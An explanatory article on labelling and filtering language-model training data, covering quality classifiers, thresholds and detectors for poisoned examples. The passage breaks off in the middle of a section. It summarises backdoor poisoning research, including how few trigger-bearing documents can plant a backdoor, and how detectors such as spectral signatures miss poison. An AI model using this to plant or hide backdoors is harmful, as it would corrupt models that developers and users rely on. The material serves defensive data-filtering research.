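# Graded and binary labels for filtering training data and detecting poisoned examples

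## Labels, scores and the actions taken on them

Data filtering means deciding, before training, which examples a machine learning model will learn from and how much each will count. A large language model learns by predicting text, and its developers gather most of that text from the public web, in amounts too large for anyone to read. FineWeb, an open collection of web pages, holds about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of the raw text is of little use. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) mentions boilerplate, error messages and offensive text. It also reports that the most common 13-token sequences in the Pile, an earlier open collection, were repeated characters, including a string of dashes that occurred 11 million times.

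Developers attach a label to each example and then act on it. The label can be binary, with two values such as clean or poisoned, or it can be a graded score, which uses a number or ordered level to rate how good, harmful or suspect the example is. The action can also be binary (keep or drop the example) or graded (count it twice, or at half weight). The choice of label is separate from the choice of action, though people often treat them as one.

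### Three things to filter for

Most filtering is meant to remove low-quality text. A training run has a fixed budget of tokens, so a page of spam takes the place of a page the model might have learned from. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines quality relative to a training run: an example is high quality if using part of the training budget on it brings the model, in its current state, closer to the developer's objective. By this definition, the same page can be useful to one model and useless to another.

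Researchers also disagree about how much quality filters help. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared strictly and loosely filtered versions of the same web data and found that the poorer text did surprisingly little harm in pretraining, the long first stage of training. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that if training were perfect, learning directly from dirty data would always be best, so any gain from filtering must come from clean data being easier to optimise on. On that view, a quality filter makes training easier but does not protect the model.

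The other two kinds of filtering are meant for protection. One removes harmful knowledge, meaning text that may be accurate and well written but would give the model an ability its developers do not want it to have. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trains classifiers to mark documents or single tokens as material to forget or to retain. A quality filter would remove little of this text, since an expert text on a dangerous subject is likely to score well.

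The remaining target is poisoned examples, which someone has deliberately inserted or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The motives vary. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes poisoning as protest, including by artists who use the tool Nightshade to alter their images before posting them. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that tried to get AI models to reproduce propaganda.

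A small number of documents can poison a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

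### Degree and uncertainty

Quality is a matter of degree, so a score of 2.5 out of 5 can describe a page that teaches a moderate amount about photosynthesis. Poisoning is binary because either someone planted or altered the example in order to change the model, or nobody did. A poisoning score of 0.3 therefore describes the detector's evidence rather than the degree to which the document is poisoned. If the detector is calibrated, about 30% of the documents with that score are poisoned, but many detectors are not calibrated.

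A better grader who spends longer on the photosynthesis page may still give it 2.5, because that is the correct score. But when an investigator obtains the edit history of a suspect document, the estimated probability that it is poisoned should move closer to 0 or 1, because the history reduces the investigator's uncertainty.

Doubt about whether an example is poisoned can be hard to remove, because attackers have reason to create it. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguishes label-flipping attacks, in which the attacker changes an example's label, from clean-label attacks, in which the label looks right and even an expert can't see the harmful change. A detector may well give similar middling scores to clean-label poisoned examples and harmless ones.

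Some poisoned examples do more damage than others, but the damage depends heavily on how many of them there are. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed where attacks with 250 of the same kind succeeded, so it would be hard to assign each document a fixed amount of harm. The damage a document does is also different from the probability that it is poisoned, which detectors are usually designed to estimate.

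Filtering out harmful knowledge involves both degree of danger and uncertainty. A general virology textbook is less dangerous than a working laboratory protocol, and a classifier may misclassify either one. Quality scores can also reflect uncertainty, even though they look like measures of degree. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a classifier that separates clean lines of web text from poor ones, with its scores adjusted to serve as probabilities. A score of 0.7 therefore means that a line is probably clean, not that its quality is fairly good. In a sample of a million lines, 8% scored below 0.50 and 25% below 0.90. A yes/no label would mark the roughly 17% in between as clean without recording the uncertainty.

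### The label and the action

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* divides data selection methods into a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to determine whether the example is included and, in some cases, how many times. Either component can be binary. In the survey's terms, filtering includes an example zero times or once, while mixing can include it any whole number of times.

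Xu and colleagues describe data selection as a special case of reweighting. Let q_i be the probability of drawing example i at a given training step. Reweighting allows any set of non-negative q_i that add up to 1. Selection gives each of the k retained examples q_i = 1/k and every dropped example q_i = 0.

The two choices give four combinations, and real systems exist for all of them. The makers of C4, a web collection from 2020, dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, was built. *Olmo 3* (2025) and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe the other two examples, which come from the training data of recent open models.

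| | Binary action | Graded action |
|---|---|---|
| **Binary label** | C4: drop any page with a listed word, keep the rest | *Olmo 3*: mathematics pages are in the chosen set or not, and the set is repeated about 4.5 times |
| **Graded score** | FineWeb-Edu: score pages from 0 to 5, keep those at 3 or above | *Beam Model Technical Report*: sort pages into twenty quality tiers, repeat better tiers more often, up to about twice |

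A graded action based on a binary label can take only two levels, here a repeat rate of about 4.5 or zero. A cutoff on a graded score determines which pages enter the mathematics set, but the repeat rate applies to the set as a whole, so score differences above the cutoff have no further effect.

Some systems keep or drop each example at random with a probability set by its score, so the action is binary for a single example but graded across many. The developers of GPT-3 filtered web pages this way, scoring them by their resemblance to trusted text and giving pages with higher scores a higher chance of being kept. The rule that *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* reproduces gives a page with score s between 0 and 1 a probability of (2 − s)^(−α) of being kept, where α is a positive constant. A page with a score of 1 was always kept, and a page with a low score was sometimes kept.

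The most common practice is to compute a graded score, choose a threshold (the score at which the action changes from keep to drop), and discard everything on the wrong side. Xu and colleagues report that hand-written rules and scores from separate models are still the standard way to build large open collections, mainly because they take little computation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* examines the usual form of quality filtering, which trains a classifier to tell a small trusted set from the general web, ranks all documents by the classifier's score and keeps the top fraction. Filters tend to use a score and a threshold even for questions that sound binary, such as whether a page is in English. C4 required a classifier probability of 0.99, the later RefinedWeb collection 0.65, and Dolma 0.5.

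*Edu-QuRating* (2026) follows the same pattern with more scores. It rates documents for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and keeps only those above the median on all three. This rule would keep one document in eight if the scores were independent, and half if they agreed perfectly. It discards a document that is just below the median on one scale even if it is near the top on the other two.

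The choice of threshold can greatly change how much data is kept, as FineWeb-Edu shows. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Lowering the threshold by one point therefore adds more than a quarter of the whole collection. FineWeb-Edu's developers chose 3, which gave the best average results among the thresholds they tried on a model of 1.71 billion parameters. But other developers, including the *EngGPT2* (2026) team, also train on the filtered data, and a threshold that suited one small model may not suit theirs.

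Storing the scores lets developers change the filtering threshold later. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that applied educational scores while loading the data, keeping the top 50% of documents in one phase of training and the top 35% in the next. Each phase still either kept or dropped each document, but with the scores available, the developers could raise the threshold without preparing a new version of the dataset.

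A binary label can keep information that a graded score loses. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) scored the training pictures for an image generator and sorted them into quality tiers, but it also used binary filters to drop pictures with faults that a single number captures poorly. A picture can be attractive overall but have one disqualifying defect, which an average score would hide.

### One million examples, 1,000 of them poisoned

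The quality of a filter is easiest to judge with numbers. Suppose a dataset contains one million examples, of which 1,000 are poisoned. The figures here are invented for illustration. The base rate, the share of bad examples before any filtering, is 0.1%. A detector scores every example, and its users choose a threshold above which they flag an example as suspect. The result might look like this:

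| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of bad examples that the detector flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. About eleven of every twelve flagged examples are therefore clean, even though recall is high and the false-positive rate is low.

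The reason is the base rate. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

When bad examples are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates. To reach a precision of 50% at the same recall, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, eleven times lower. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about documents that a model looks up while answering. Poisoning is also rare there, so false alerts outnumber true detections unless the false-positive rate is extremely low. The paper recommends treating flagged documents as candidates for further checking. It is feasible to review the 10,890 flagged examples but not the full million.

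The base rate can be much lower than 0.1%. Souly and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.00016% for their largest model. At that rate, a million examples of equal length would include one or two poisoned ones, and the same detector would raise roughly 7,000 false alarms for each one it caught.

Real detectors can also do worse than the invented one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which also tests defences for looked-up documents, reports that one defence, DRS, missed 70% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. DRS still ranked passages fairly well, at best scoring a poisoned passage above a clean one about 88% of the time. At those error rates, it would flag 300 of the poisoned examples in the million, along with 34,965 clean ones.

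How much these errors matter depends on what is being filtered. Losing 9,990 of 999,000 clean examples is probably harmless if they are a random 1%, but less so if they have something in common. The word list used for C4 had this problem, since such lists tend to remove legal and medical text. The detector with 90% recall misses 100 poisoned examples, and the one with 30% recall misses 700. If the attack resembled the gibberish backdoor, 100 would be too few to work and 700 would be more than enough. Other attacks may need more or fewer poisoned examples, so it isn't safe to assume that 100 would always be too few.

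The table also doesn't show how far above the threshold each flagged example scored. With a threshold of 0.5, examples that score 0.51 and 0.99 are both flagged, and a binary filter removes both. The remaining questions are how much useful information the yes/no label loses, and when a developer who keeps that information and acts on it ends up with a different model. Acting on the scores may also do harm, for instance if a doubtful example stays in the data at reduced weight and turns out to be one of the 1,000.

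## Scoring documents for quality

Large language models can judge the quality of a page fairly well, but running them on a whole web collection takes a lot of computation. A model with 70 billion parameters would need roughly two million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to process FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. This estimate assumes two operations per parameter for each token and 300 trillion operations per second. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that scoring the collection for FineWeb-Edu took 6,000 GPU-hours. The developers had a large model grade a small sample of pages, trained a small classifier to predict the grades, and ran the classifier on the rest.

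### From a sample to the whole corpus

For FineWeb-Edu, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, graded a sample of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 by adding points. Under the grading prompt, a page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertising. It can earn the second even if its treatment is superficial or disorganised, but to earn the third it must be fit for teaching and introduce key concepts from school curricula. Only a page perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school earns the fifth. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses this prompt, adding only information about the language. The prompt's wording favours school material, so an excellent research article could easily miss the top grades.

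The large model's grades also need checking. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 50 hand-labelled Romanian texts and 50 translated pages that kept their FineWeb-Edu scores to choose a model, a prompt and a prompt language for labelling a larger sample. A hundred texts should be enough to identify a bad grader, but not to tell reliably which of two good graders is better.

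*MegaWika 2* (2025), which describes a collection of Wikipedia articles and their sources, compared a model's grades for the sources with human grades. On a five-point scale, the linear (Pearson) correlation was 0.84, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the documents, was 0.68. The gap may exist because the model and the humans agreed about obviously broken pages but agreed less about how to order the rest.

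The small classifier uses a much simpler representation of the page. For FineWeb-Edu, an embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers representing its content. Linear regression then found the weighted sum of those numbers that came closest to the grades. Other developers use fastText, a simple classifier that works from words and short word sequences and doesn't need a graphics processor.

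With a threshold of 3, the FineWeb-Edu classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on pages held back for testing. F1 combines precision and recall. If the two were equal here, nearly one in five of the pages that passed would have a grade below 3 from the large model.

### Grades and yes/no labels

FineWeb-Edu's grades are ordinal: a 4 ranks above a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. Linear regression treats the steps as equal. A finer scale doesn't solve this problem. *MegaWika 2* also tried grades from 1 to 100, which it calls continuous but describes as fine-grained ordinal labels.

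A binary label records only whether a page belongs in the good class. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a language model read each sampled page and marked it keep or drop. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), a benchmark for comparing ways of building training sets, labelled text by its source, which takes less work. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from highly rated answers on Reddit's ExplainLikeImFive forum. The bad examples were random web pages. Because nobody judged individual pages, the resulting score measures resemblance to instructions and answers.

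A grade gives more information about each page than a yes/no keep label, but the grader has to apply several boundaries consistently instead of one. Beam's judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on a small set of pages that the developers picked by hand to expose errors. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

### How yes/no labels produce a graded score

Suppose the judge kept 70 of 100 pages that a classifier can barely distinguish. The classifier can't separate those 70 from the rest, so under the usual training objective its best prediction is about 0.7 for all 100. Scores between 0 and 1 therefore come from pages that the classifier can't fully separate. A classifier that predicted every label with certainty would give only scores of 0 and 1, so it couldn't rank the kept pages against each other.

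The score also has an exact meaning when the two classes are the same size. Let p_H(x) be the probability of page x in the high-quality class and p_L(x) its probability in the low-quality class. Each class makes up half of the training examples, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from the high-quality class as

s(x) = ½ p_H(x) / (½ p_H(x) + ½ p_L(x)) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_L(x)).

Dividing the top and bottom by p_L(x) gives

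s(x) = r / (1 + r), where r = p_H(x) / p_L(x).

The quantity r is the likelihood ratio. A page that is equally probable in both classes has r = 1 and a score of 0.5. A ratio of 3 gives 0.75, and a ratio of 99 gives 0.99. Since s always rises with r, ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio. A real classifier only approximates this, because the derivation assumes the best possible classifier.

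The share of high-quality examples in the training set, π, changes the scores but not their order. The score is πr / (πr + 1 − π), so a page with a ratio r of 3 scores 0.75 when π = 0.5 but 0.25 when π = 0.1. Without calibration, the score therefore isn't the probability that a page from the open web is good.

*Perplexed by Quality* (2022) describes a fastText classifier for harmful text that reached an F1 score of 91% in testing but then marked nearly 65% of the records in OSCAR, a large web collection, as harmful. The researchers considered that proportion unrealistic. The likely cause is that the web differed from the training examples in its share of harmful text and probably in other ways.

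### What a high score favours

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows that the ratio used in this kind of filter can favor web pages because they are unlike the ordinary web, although developers often describe the filter as a search for pages that resemble a trusted set. Let p_H be a page's probability in the trusted set and p_L its probability in the ordinary web. Suppose page A has p_H = 0.02 and p_L = 0.02, and page B has p_H = 0.005 and p_L = 0.0005. Page A is four times as probable as page B in the trusted set, but its ratio is 1 and its score is 0.5. Page B has a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91 because it is so improbable in the ordinary web.

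The filter keeps web pages whose ratio r is at least some cutoff τ. Because p_L = p_H / r, the density of the kept pages is proportional to p_H / r above the cutoff and zero below it. The filtered data is therefore in effect the trusted set with everything that resembles the ordinary web removed and the rest given weights that shrink as r grows.

To test this, the researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on web data filtered with several trusted sets at different levels of strictness. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filters became stricter. But for most of the trusted sets, the models' loss on the trusted text (their error in predicting it) fell at first and then rose. When the trusted set was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

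The researchers explained the pattern by splitting KnowledgePile into ten parts according to classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. They also tried importance sampling, which selects web pages so that the sample matches the trusted set. Models trained on that sample predicted the trusted text better, but when OpenOrca was the trusted set, models trained on the classifier's selection had better test results.

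Another experiment gives good evidence that a second, stricter round of filtering helped, but weaker evidence that filtered web text can beat carefully curated text. A model trained on filtered data scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for a model trained directly on the high-quality set. Because no curated set was large enough, the high-quality set was the top 20% of the web according to a classifier based on OpenOrca. The filtered data was the top 1% according to a second classifier, which used that 20% as its trusted set.

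Because p_L is in the denominator, the choice of bad examples matters as much as the choice of good ones. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, first used random web pages as the bad class. They then tried pages that an earlier classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages were typically fluent but not very useful, so a page can't earn a high ratio against them just by being fluent. They report that the change improved results in high-resource languages such as French and Spanish.

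A classifier may also score documents by format rather than quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined outliers from a fastText classifier trained on DCLM's sources and suggests that the classifier had learned to score news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. The paper promotes a rival method, and a few outliers can't show how common the problem is. Still, one would expect this error when most of the examples labeled good are questions and answers.

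Turki and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. This could mean that quality looks similar across languages, or that the trusted sets share formatting in every language. The researchers say they can't determine which.

### Evidence for binary and ordinal labels

The strongest results for binary labels come from Beam. Its developers had their judge label several hundred thousand pages chosen from a sample of 522 million. The best sampling recipe combined a core of ordinary web pages with extra pages in rare formats and pages that an earlier classifier had given middling or high scores. The developers then trained a small classifier on the labels, as well as a fastText classifier for comparison.

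They tested these two classifiers and the public ones from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu in three ways. AUC in the table below is the chance that a classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last row, another judge model compared about 100 pages in a pairwise tournament to produce a reference ranking.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | fastText on Beam's labels | Beam's own classifier |
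|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's keep labels on ordinary web pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Agreement with the reference ranking (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

Beam's classifiers had an advantage in these tests. The first test uses labels from the same judge that labeled their training data, and Beam's developers also set up the judge that produced the reference ranking. With about 100 pages, a correlation of 0.017 is indistinguishable from zero, but the gap between 0.371 and 0.878 is too large to be chance. The two public classifiers rank in opposite orders in the second and third rows, so the choice of test could change which one a developer prefers.

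Training runs give better evidence because they measure the resulting models. Beam's developers sorted the same English web pages into quality tiers with each classifier, applied a common schedule for repeating the better tiers, and trained models of increasing size. On general web text, their own classifier was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's, meaning that training with DCLM's ranking would take about 35% more computation to reach the same loss. The developers treat differences below 5% as noise.

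DCLM's classifier can still be useful despite these results. In the original *DataComp-LM* experiments, it beat every other quality filter in the comparison, with a main benchmark score of 30.2 against 29.0 for a filter based on perplexity. Those experiments kept only the top 10% of documents, so the order of the other 90% made no difference. Beam's developers wanted to weight tiers differently, so they needed a ranking that was reliable over a much wider range.

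It is also unclear how much of Beam's advantage comes from using binary labels. DCLM's labels were binary too, and its fastText classifier differs from Beam's mainly in training data. Labeling pages individually rather than by source raised the rank correlation from 0.017 to 0.687. FineWeb-Edu differs from Beam in its judge, sample and classifier, and its labels measure educational value. Beam shows that yes/no labels are enough to produce a detailed ranking, but showing that they are better than grades would require both kinds of label from the same judge for the same pages.

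Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, came closer to a direct comparison. To select medical text, they had Llama-3-70B grade pages with a five-point prompt modelled on FineWeb-Edu's. They compared regression classifiers with binary ones by using the selected text in the last stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model. Regression gave the best models, and they adopted it for mathematics as well.

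They don't give figures for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They probably made the binary labels by splitting the five-point grades into two groups, which would have discarded information the judge had supplied. Beam's judge answered a yes/no question from the start. The two findings are therefore compatible. A developer who already has grades should probably train on them, and one who is starting fresh may do just as well with a good yes/no judge.

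Ostapenko and colleagues also tried thresholds from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and found that 2.5 worked best. About 28% of FineWeb-Edu scored above 2.5 on their medical scale. When they used only the highest-scoring documents, the model did worse than one that continued training on its ordinary data. They suspect that the top documents were too similar. This fits with *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, in which a quality filter helps mainly by removing bad pages.

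### Errors along the scale

ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) used DeepSeek-V2-Chat to grade 222,066 code files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. The developers then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter regression model on the grades. They chose regression over a binary classifier because they wanted to make finer distinctions and set a threshold anywhere on the scale. A grader with a low average error can still make large errors at particular grades.

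That freedom requires the scorer to be accurate at every grade, so they measured its error separately for each grade on 1,178 test files. The error averaged 0.91 points over all the files and 1.37 points when each of the eleven grades counted equally. The second figure is higher because the scorer did worse on grades with fewer files.

Files that deserved a zero were especially hard to identify. The prompt reserved this grade for files such as long configurations, stored data and automatically generated code, regardless of their other merits. This is a yes/no rule at the bottom of a graded scale, and regression handles such a rule badly. If a file is equally likely to deserve a 0 or a 7, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 3.5, which is certain to be wrong. *Seed-Coder* dropped only about the lowest-scoring 10% of files, so such errors could let through some of the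 files that the rule was meant to remove. A separate binary filter for these files might have worked better.

The developers also graded web pages about code. Forums, even those with valuable content, tended to score lower than shopping and documentation sites because forum pages were less neatly structured. Careful grading by a language model can therefore favour format over content too.

### Scores from likelihoods

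Some older methods scored text directly by the probabilities that a language model assigns to it. *CCNet* (2019) trained a small language model for each language on text from the desired domain, then measured each web page's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. It divided the pages in each language into three equal groups by perplexity. In the notation above, this method uses p_H without dividing by p_L, so it favours typical text and can't favour a page for being unlike the ordinary web.

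Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used likelihoods to find harmful text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data and wrote trigger phrases, short statements of the racist, jingoistic or hateful views they wanted to remove. These phrases are unrelated to the triggers that activate a backdoor. They appended each phrase to an excerpt from the start of a document and measured the model's log-likelihood for the phrase. If the phrase was a probable continuation, the document probably expressed similar views.

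This score is also a likelihood ratio in disguise. For a phrase t and a document d, Bayes' rule gives

p(t | d) = p(t) × p(d | t) / p(d).

For any one phrase t, p(t) is the same for every document d, so ranking documents by p(t | d) is the same as ranking them by how much more probable each document is before that phrase than in general. Ngo and colleagues took each document's highest score over all the phrases and applied a single threshold, a log-likelihood of −4.0. Because p(t) differs between phrases, this gives more influence to phrases that are common in general.

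After a word list had removed explicit content and slurs, the filter made the dataset 3.7% smaller. Human evaluators judged 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those proposed for keeping. The score helped identify harmful documents, but over 90% of the proposed removals weren't harmful. Another 5.86% of the proposed removals were counterspeech or neutral discussion of sensitive topics, which tends to use the same language as the views it discusses.

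Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text, as measured by Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. They did slightly worse on two language-modelling tests than models trained on unfiltered data, but better than models trained on data filtered by the word list alone. The method took a lot of compute because models of 128 million and 355 million parameters didn't reliably find text related to the phrases. It could also miss views that were rare in the model's training data or that appeared after that data was collected.

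Classifiers trained on labelled examples have largely replaced such methods, both for general quality and for harmful subjects such as weapons. A developer can now describe the unwanted text in a prompt, have a large model label a sample, and run a lightweight classifier such as fastText, trained on those labels, on the rest. Likelihood-based scores are still used, however. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) reports that KenLM, a simple language model of the kind used in *CCNet*, outperformed fastText when both were trained on the same data. Its proposed filter combines a "good" model with a "bad" one, so the score again takes the low-quality distribution into account.

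## Scoring examples for poisoning

A quality classifier learns from labelled examples of good and bad pages, but someone searching for poisoned examples usually has no such labels, because the attacker chooses the trigger and keeps it secret. Most detectors therefore train a model on the suspect data and look for signs of poisoning, such as an improbable label, an unusual internal representation or gradient, or a loss that changes oddly during training.

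Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In a typical backdoor attack on such a classifier, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training pictures and changes their labels to a target class. Many tests use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes.

### Improbable labels

Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan (2020), in *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss*, score each example by its likelihood under the class it claims to belong to. They designed the score for a clean-label attack, in which the attacker starts from a base picture b and looks for a picture x that minimises

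‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the list of numbers (features) that the network computes in its second-to-last layer, t is a picture from another class, and β balances the two terms. The resulting picture looks like b and has b's correct label, but its features resemble t's.

The defence trains the network so that the features of each class y form a round Gaussian cloud with its centre at μ_y. An example's score is the density of that cloud at its features, and the logarithm of the score is

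log p(f(x) | y) = constant − ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖².

The score therefore depends only on the distance between an example and the centre of its claimed class. The developer drops every example that scores at or below a threshold T. A poisoned picture with another class's features gets a low score, but so does an unusual clean picture. The method also needs a feature network that the attacker hasn't poisoned, so it assumes the developer starts from a network already trained on other data.

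Yaseen and colleagues tested the score with 100 poisoned pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, most poisoned pictures had low likelihoods and most clean ones had high likelihoods. They plotted results for many thresholds without recommending one. Their CIFAR-10 network had not finished converging, so the experiment is good evidence only for very simple pictures.

Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, use a classifier's own probabilities. Their target is poison that lowers a model's general accuracy, without a trigger. They train a classifier on the suspect data and give example n the score

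l_n = p(y_n | x_n),

which is the probability that the classifier assigns to the example's existing label. They sort the examples by score, cut where the sorted curve rises most steeply, remove everything below the cut and train again. The developer doesn't have to guess how much poison there is. Müller and colleagues also suggest giving the sorted list to a human expert, which would make use of the full ranking.

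These two likelihoods can give different results. Suppose classes A and B have centres at 0 and 10 on a line, and an example labelled A lies at −10. Its log density under A is −50 plus the constant, so a density threshold would probably remove it. But it is twice as far from B, so a classifier that compares the two classes gives label A a probability of almost 1. So l_n can miss unusual examples even though it can find wrong labels.

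Müller and colleagues tested seven small datasets with 100 to 300 training examples each. With 10% poison, two rounds of filtering raised average test accuracy from 0.89 to 0.94. They report average false-positive and false-negative rates of about 0.02, but these appear to be shares of the whole dataset. Their random baseline has 0.09 for both, which fits this interpretation because randomly removing 10% of the data would miss 90% of the poison, or 9% of the dataset. If this interpretation is right, the method missed about 22% of the poison on average, and 55% on a spam-detection dataset. With no poison, it still removed 1.9% of the data, because every sorted curve has a steepest point.

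The method would probably do worse against a backdoor that the classifier has learned, because the trigger makes the attacker's label probable. Gao, Peng and colleagues found in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025) that pictures with a white-square trigger had lower losses than clean pictures throughout training. Removing the pictures with the least probable labels would then remove clean ones first.

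### Outliers in internal representations

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compare the examples within each class. They train a model on the suspect data and record each example's representation r_i, the numbers that a late layer computes for it. They subtract the class average r̄ and find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

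s_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)².

If the poisoned examples form a separate group, v should point roughly from the clean group to the poisoned one. Suppose a class has five examples with two-dimensional representations, and one of them, E, is poisoned. The average representation is (2, 0).

| Example | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
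| B, clean | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| C, clean | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| D, clean | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| E, poisoned | (8, 0) | (6, 0) | 36 |

The squared horizontal values add up to 46 and the squared vertical values to 10. The products of the horizontal and vertical values add up to 0, so v is horizontal, (1, 0). Each score is then the square of the example's centred horizontal value, and E's is by far the highest.

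A quota turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. Tran, Li and Madry remove 1.5 times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned, starting with the highest scores. In the example, a quota of one removes only E, while a quota of two also removes A or B. The developer has to assume a poison rate to set the quota, and the quota removes examples even from a class with no poisoned ones.

The ranking can also be wrong. If C and D move to (1, 6) and (1, −6), the squared vertical values add up to 74 and v becomes vertical. C and D then score 36 each, A and B score 1 each, and E, the poisoned example, scores 0. E ranks last because the clean examples vary more among themselves than E differs from them.

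Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, used spectral signatures as a baseline and found that its average recall was only 10.74% over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Recall seems to have been low partly because the method could flag only a limited number of pictures, and the limit was too low. In tests with a different network, it found 28.5% of the poison in two of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.00%. Those attacks each poisoned 5,000 pictures, so it found 1,425, which is exactly 15% of a class with 5,000 poisoned and 4,500 clean pictures. The limit was apparently 15% of the class, although over half of the class was poison, so even a perfect ranking could not have raised recall above 28.5%.

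Another problem is that clean examples get the higher scores when more than half of a class is poisoned. If a share p of the class is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned groups are a distance d apart along v, the average lies pd from the clean group and (1 − p)d from the poisoned group. This reversal may be why, in another of the CIFAR-10 tests, the method found 0.04% of the poison and filled nearly all of its quota with clean pictures.

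### Activation gradients

Yuan and colleagues' own method, AGPD, compares gradients instead of representations. They reason that a backdoored model produces similar representations for clean and poisoned pictures in the target class, even though the pictures are very different, but that the gradients may still differ. For each picture, they calculate how the model's output for the labelled class would change if the activations in a layer changed. They then average over positions in the picture to get a vector g(x) with one number per channel.

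The method needs at least one clean reference picture x₀ for each class, and the main tests used ten. It measures the cosine of the angle between g(x) and g(x₀), and finds the picture x* whose gradient points furthest away from the reference. It then calculates how much the cosines to x₀ and x* differ across the class, which gives the class a dispersion ρ. A class counts as a target if

(ρ − median ρ) / (1.4826 × MAD) ≥ e² ≈ 7.39,

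where MAD is the median distance of the classes' dispersions from their median.

Only pictures in a target class receive individual scores. Let c₀ be the cosine between a picture's gradient and the reference's, and c* the cosine with the furthest picture's gradient. The score is

s(x) = (1 − c*) / ((1 − c*) + (1 − c₀)).

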